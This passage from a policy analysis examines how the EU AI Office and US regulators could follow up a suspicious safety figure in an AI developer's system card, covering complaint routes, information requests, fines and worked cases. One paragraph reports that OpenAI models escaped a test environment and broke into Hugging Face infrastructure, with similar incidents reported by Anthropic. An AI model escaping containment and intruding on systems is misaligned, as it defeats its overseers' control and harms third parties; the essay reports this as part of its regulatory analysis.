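| Duties under the AI Act | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Way of showing compliance | Following the code, although this is not conclusive proof | Other adequate means, such as an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the code |
| Updating a wrong risk assessment | Has promised to update the Model Report in a reasonable time and share it within five business days of approval | Has made no such promise, and must explain how its own procedure satisfies the Act |
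| Attention from the AI Office | Focuses on whether the company is following the code | May include more requests for information and for access to test the model |

Signing therefore makes a flag easier to pursue. A critic can ask a signatory whether a corrected figure triggers Measure 7.6, a standard the company has already accepted. Meta did not sign, so a critic would first have to argue about how the AI Act's general duty to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations applies to a wrong number. But the AI Office knows less about how a non-signatory manages its risks and will typically want more detail, so Meta would not necessarily have an easier time. A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but it would still have to comply with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

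## What regulators should do about a flag

An outsider can only ask how a developer arrived at a refusal rate, but the AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, can demand the records. The Commission can fine a developer that withholds them. American regulators can also act on a false safety figure, but mostly under laws about misleading statements.

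### Who can bring a flag to the AI Office

Most people who might notice an impossible percentage have no formal way to complain about it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about AI systems, which are products built with a model, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. Those articles set out the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to evaluate the most advanced models.

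The AI Office doesn't need a complaint to act, however. Article 89 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets it take the actions necessary to monitor developers, including checking whether they follow a code of practice. A critic can therefore publish the flag or write to the Office. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said the Commission learned of some AI safety incidents from the press.

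A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a legal right to complain under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks such a company to explain why it qualifies, give its reasons and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A complaint based only on an impossible percentage would be weak, because the percentage is not in itself a breach of the Act. A stronger complaint would use the percentage as evidence that the developer failed in its duty to evaluate the model properly. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a well-supported complaint can provide the factual basis for an inquiry, although it doesn't decide whether the developer is liable.

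People inside a company can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. The tool opened in November 2025, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warned that people reporting breaches of the AI Act would have no specific protection from retaliation until August 2026. An insider can supply evidence that an outsider can't calculate, such as a message warning that the grader was skipping long responses.

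The last route is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if at least a simple majority of its members vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With all 60 seats filled, that means at least 31 votes.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. A misreported number doesn't meet the first test on its own, because a model can be safe even if its documentation is wrong. To justify an alert over the invented refusal rate of 94.1%, the panel would have to connect it to a danger. It might do so if the 14 missing requests concerned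 biological weapons, other tests suggested that the model could help to make one, and the safeguards depended on the model refusing such requests.

The second test could matter if a wrong number made a powerful model look too weak to count as posing systemic risk. It is unlikely to help with the best-known models, because their developers already treat them as posing systemic risk.

Short of issuing an alert, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its own work. This will usually be more suitable than an alert, because the main problem with most flags is a lack of records.

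### The Commission's powers

The table summarises the Commission's powers as set out in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | Possible use for a flagged number |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A need for the information in order to assess compliance | Obtain the counts, exclusion log, transcripts and evaluation plan |
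| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate | Run the disputed test again |
| Request measures (Article 93) | A necessary and appropriate measure; for new safeguards, also a serious and substantiated concern arising from an evaluation | Add safeguards, or restrict or recall the model |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | A breach that the developer committed intentionally or negligently | Penalise a breach of the Act, or a misleading reply |

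The first power is the most useful for following up a flag, because the Commission doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing before using it. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is wrong. The AI Office can also start with an informal "structured dialogue", which would suit a small question, such as how many times the developer ran a test.

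If the reply is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* allow the Commission to demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When choosing experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice, because the organisations that know most about testing advanced models often work for the companies that build them.

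To find out why 14 results are missing, the Commission would have to request the exclusion log and internal messages under Article 91, because repeating the test wouldn't explain it.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to bring a developer into line with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. If the problem is a faulty evaluation, the Commission can request new safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for restricting or recalling the model, requiring only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. It would be strange to read this as making a recall easier to order than new safeguards, and a developer would certainly argue in court that a recall was disproportionate.

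The Commission has a quicker option if the developer cooperates. During a structured dialogue, the developer can offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that promise binding without finding that anyone broke the law. This is the best tool when a reported number is in doubt and nobody yet knows why. The Commission may also declare that there are no further grounds for action, but it should not do so until someone has recounted the results.

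The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears at first sight to have breached the Act. An anomalous percentage wouldn't be enough on its own, but it could support the case if the developer had apparently neglected to test a dangerous model.

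### Rights of the developer

Developers have a right to respond. Article 94 applies an existing EU product safety rule to them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The rule, in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires the authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to comment before taking it. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

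Imposing a fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential material removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file under strict conditions. These protections make sense because the Commission has moved from checking a number to deciding whether to punish the developer for it.

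The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended. A request for information restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. By then the developer may no longer have the transcripts.

### Fines for negligence and for bad answers

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

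The Commission can fine a developer only if the breach was intentional or negligent, so an honest error can still lead to a fine if a careful company would have caught it. American research-integrity rules don't treat carelessness as misconduct unless it amounts to recklessness. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any relevant commitments in a code of practice. A developer that corrects a wrong number within a week has a good argument for a smaller fine.

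The rules on fines mention incorrect, incomplete or misleading information alongside requests under Article 91, so they seem to cover replies to the Commission rather than every number a company publishes. The Act doesn't require a developer to publish a system card, so if the confidential Model Report had the right figure and only the public card was wrong, the Commission might have little basis for a fine. Once the Commission asks about the figure, though, a wrong answer could itself be an offence.

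A typo that might only embarrass a company in a system card could expose it to a fine in a formal reply, so its lawyers would have a reason to keep the reply short and vague. The Commission could reduce this risk by announcing that it won't fine companies for errors they correct quickly, unless they meant to mislead.

Another reason intent will be hard to prove is that the Commission may have to rely on whistleblowers to learn who knew about a fault and when. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention either power for general-purpose models, though the Commission can demand documents and written answers.

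### The first requests for information

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. The first concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't officially named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the Office.

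Safety incidents then became the main concern. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model repository. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss such cases.

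On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The AI Office was also still analysing the replies to its first requests. The Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work ten days later, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

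Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* overstates the requests for information by calling them an investigation. Virkkunen told reporters in November that such requests always come first and that investigations were possible later. The article also quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Act's rules don't apply while a model is being tested, but do apply if it escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission may therefore be unable to act on a flag about a model still being tested until the company releases that model.

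None of the requests described publicly up to early December 2026 concerned a disputed test score. In those requests, the Commission began with broad questions and moved to specific ones about ten weeks later. That pace would be too slow for checking a refusal rate that affects the safeguards on a model already in use. The developer could count the refusals in an afternoon, so the AI Office should ask for the count separately and expect it within days.

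The Commission may also be slow to impose fines, according to one industry forecast. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber major fines in the first year. He based this on the early enforcement of other EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity, which is a reasonable comparison but weak evidence.

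### American laws

In the United States, a regulator would mostly ask whether the developer misled anyone. The laws differ in the state of mind the regulator must prove.

| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Whether an anomaly could start a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | No proof of intent, but an exception for statements that were in good faith and reasonable | Yes, if the number concerns catastrophic risk and the error is material |
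| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements in large developers' safety disclosures | Knowledge, in the bill passed in 2025; later amendments brought the law closer to California's | Yes, as a reason to look for a false statement |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | Audits of developers | Not relevant to whether an audit takes place | It wouldn't need to, because an auditor can check a number without an allegation |
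| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Deceptive claims in business | No proof of intent | Yes, if the claim is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them |

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. To qualify for its good-faith exception, a developer must have honestly believed its statement and been reasonable in making it. If a company sincerely believed its refusal rate was 94.1% but had ignored an engineer's warning about the grader, a court could still find that publishing the number was unreasonable. A typing error of 0.6 percentage points would probably not be a violation, because it would rarely be material.

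The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass deaths. It could therefore apply to a wrong refusal rate for biological weapons, but not to one for insults.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. An anomaly would be much less useful if the attorney general had to prove knowledge, since the 94.1% figure doesn't show what anyone at the company knew. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, could find a bad number before a critic does if their work includes recalculating published results.

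The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, has the broadest power. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests had found 53% on general text. A developer that promoted a wrong refusal rate to customers could face a similar case. A case over a number deep in a system card that few customers had read would be harder to bring. The FTC also usually can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on deception.

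In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this. The dispute was about how to interpret the framework, so it offers little guidance on how California would treat a suspicious statistic. Virkkunen has also said that several US states are investigating the recent AI incidents, but these again concern what the models did.

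### Matching the response to the flag

A regulator should base its response on how strong the anomaly is and whether a plausible corrected value would cross a danger threshold.

An anomaly's strength here means how well it holds up against ordinary explanations, and it depends little on the p-value. The 94.1% figure is a weak anomaly as long as unreported repeat runs could explain it. If the developer confirms that it ran the test once and counted all 150 requests, the anomaly becomes strong, because the figure must then be wrong.

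A corrected value is plausible if it fits what the regulator knows about the test. If 14 results are missing, the lowest plausible rate counts all 14 as failures. A regulator that also assumed the developer invented the other 136 results would have to treat every published number as dangerous. If the developer hasn't set a threshold, the regulator should ask what result would have changed the developer's decision.

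The following responses are recommendations, and the AI Act doesn't spell them out.

| | No plausible value crosses the threshold | A plausible value crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak anomaly | An informal question and a note of the answer | An informal request for the counts, with a deadline of a few days |
| Strong anomaly | A correction, and a check for the same fault in other results | A formal request for records, temporary safeguards, and a new test if the records don't resolve the doubt |

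None of these responses requires the regulator to decide whether anyone is to blame. A temporary safeguard is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is unsafe, is greater than the harm the safeguard itself would do. If leaving a weak safeguard in place would do 20 times as much harm as a few weeks of extra filtering, the filtering is worthwhile when the chance that the model is unsafe is above 5%.

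In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, an impossible percentage had a 75% chance of being wrong in some way. If one in ten of those faults concealed a failure to meet the release standard, the chance of such a failure would be 7.5%, enough to justify the filtering. But the chance of deliberate misreporting was 2.8%, far too low to justify a penalty.

A regulator could abuse this reasoning by assuming a harm large enough to justify almost any restriction, however small the chance that the restriction is needed. Precautions taken in response to a flag should therefore be easy to reverse, and should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator finds new evidence. Extra filtering is easier to reverse than a recall, after which some of a developer's customers may never return.

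Regulators need proof of negligence or intent before they penalize a developer. The EU allows fines for negligence, but the Commission should fine developers only for failures that a careful company would have prevented, such as repeating a grading fault in a second system card after someone had reported it. Fining a developer for its first typo would do little for safety. If the Commission suspects deliberate bias, it needs evidence of the developer's reasons, such as a concealed change to the evaluation plan or valid test runs left out because they looked bad.

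### Three cases

Suppose first that the AI Office asks about the 94.1%, and the developer replies the next day that the model refused 142 of 150 requests, or 94.7%, and that someone mistyped the figure. The Office should ask for the log entry that confirms the count, check that the developer has corrected the system card and the Model Report, and close the matter. A formal request would waste time, and a fine would be out of proportion to a typing error.

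In the second case, the developer replies that it counted 136 requests and the model refused 128 of them, so the true refusal rate could be above or below its 90% release standard. The AI Office should ask for the 14 missing transcripts and the exclusion log, and invite the developer to tighten its filters until someone has read these records. If the developer agrees to tighten them, the Commission could make that commitment binding.

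The transcripts should show within days whether the model meets the standard. If it does, the developer can remove the extra filters. Otherwise, it needs better safeguards and a new risk assessment. Either way, the Commission can take longer to find out why the 14 requests were missing. A recorded fault in the grader would point to an honest error, though possibly a negligent one. If the log showed that someone had removed only failures, the Commission would have a reason to open proceedings.

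In the third case, the developer will not provide any records. An outsider could do little about this, but the Commission can formally request them and fine the developer for ignoring the request, without proving that the refusal rate was wrong. It can also evaluate the model on the ground that it has too little information. Until it has a result, it should disregard the published rate.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing the Commission than for refusing an outsider, because the Commission's outside experts must protect confidential material. If the developer still refuses, the fine should be for the refusal. The developer may be hiding a bad result, or its lawyers may object to the request on principle, and the Commission shouldn't treat either as equivalent to fraud.

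If a developer deleted its records under a routine policy before anyone raised a question, the Commission would have to show that the deletion was at least negligent before penalizing it. A penalty would not recover the records, so it would be better to start with a new test.

### Whether scrutiny punishes openness

A developer that publishes more numbers will tend to get more flags. With the invented error rates used earlier, checking 1,000 percentages would produce about 36 flags, while checking 50 from an equally careless and dishonest company would produce about two. A regulator that counted flags would conclude that the more open company was 18 times as bad, and other companies would learn to publish less.

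This is a serious objection, because much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from disclosures that the law doesn't require. Martino Lena points out that a developer can comply with the EU code while disclosing little, or can choose to disclose much more. It is hard to say how strongly companies would react, but removing an optional table from a system card would take almost no effort.

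The easiest remedy is to compare flag rates rather than counts. Thirty-six flags in 1,000 numbers is a slightly lower rate than two in 50, and neither is alarming. Regulators should also check the companies that publish least. The AI Office could choose 20 figures at random from each developer's confidential Model Report and ask for the counts behind them, so that a company could no longer avoid questions by shortening its public system card. If 10% of the figures were wrong, as in the worked example, the Office would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

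The August requests about training data are a precedent for this. The AI Office sent them to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks, so the most cooperative companies received fewer formal demands.

Martino Lena proposes another way to make disclosure more equal. The AI Office would publish a list of the points at which developers have to make value judgements, such as whether to count a refusal as a sign of ability, and every developer would have to explain its choice at each one. The Office could then compare companies and question those whose choices were unusual. This would help especially with aggressive elicitation choices, because a developer that explained its scoring rule would no longer stand out merely for mentioning it. It would do less to prevent deliberate bias, since a dishonest developer could give a false explanation.

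Regulators could also agree not to fine a developer for negligence if it reports an error before anyone else notices it, or corrects one promptly after a flag. Research universities made a similar argument when they warned that automatic investigations would discourage scientists from reporting errors.

If regulators promise not to penalize developers for errors they correct, a developer could publish flattering numbers without checking them and correct only the ones that critics catch. The protection should therefore cover only the first occurrence of a fault, and only if the developer also looks for the same fault in its other results. It shouldn't cover a developer that knew about the error when it published the number.
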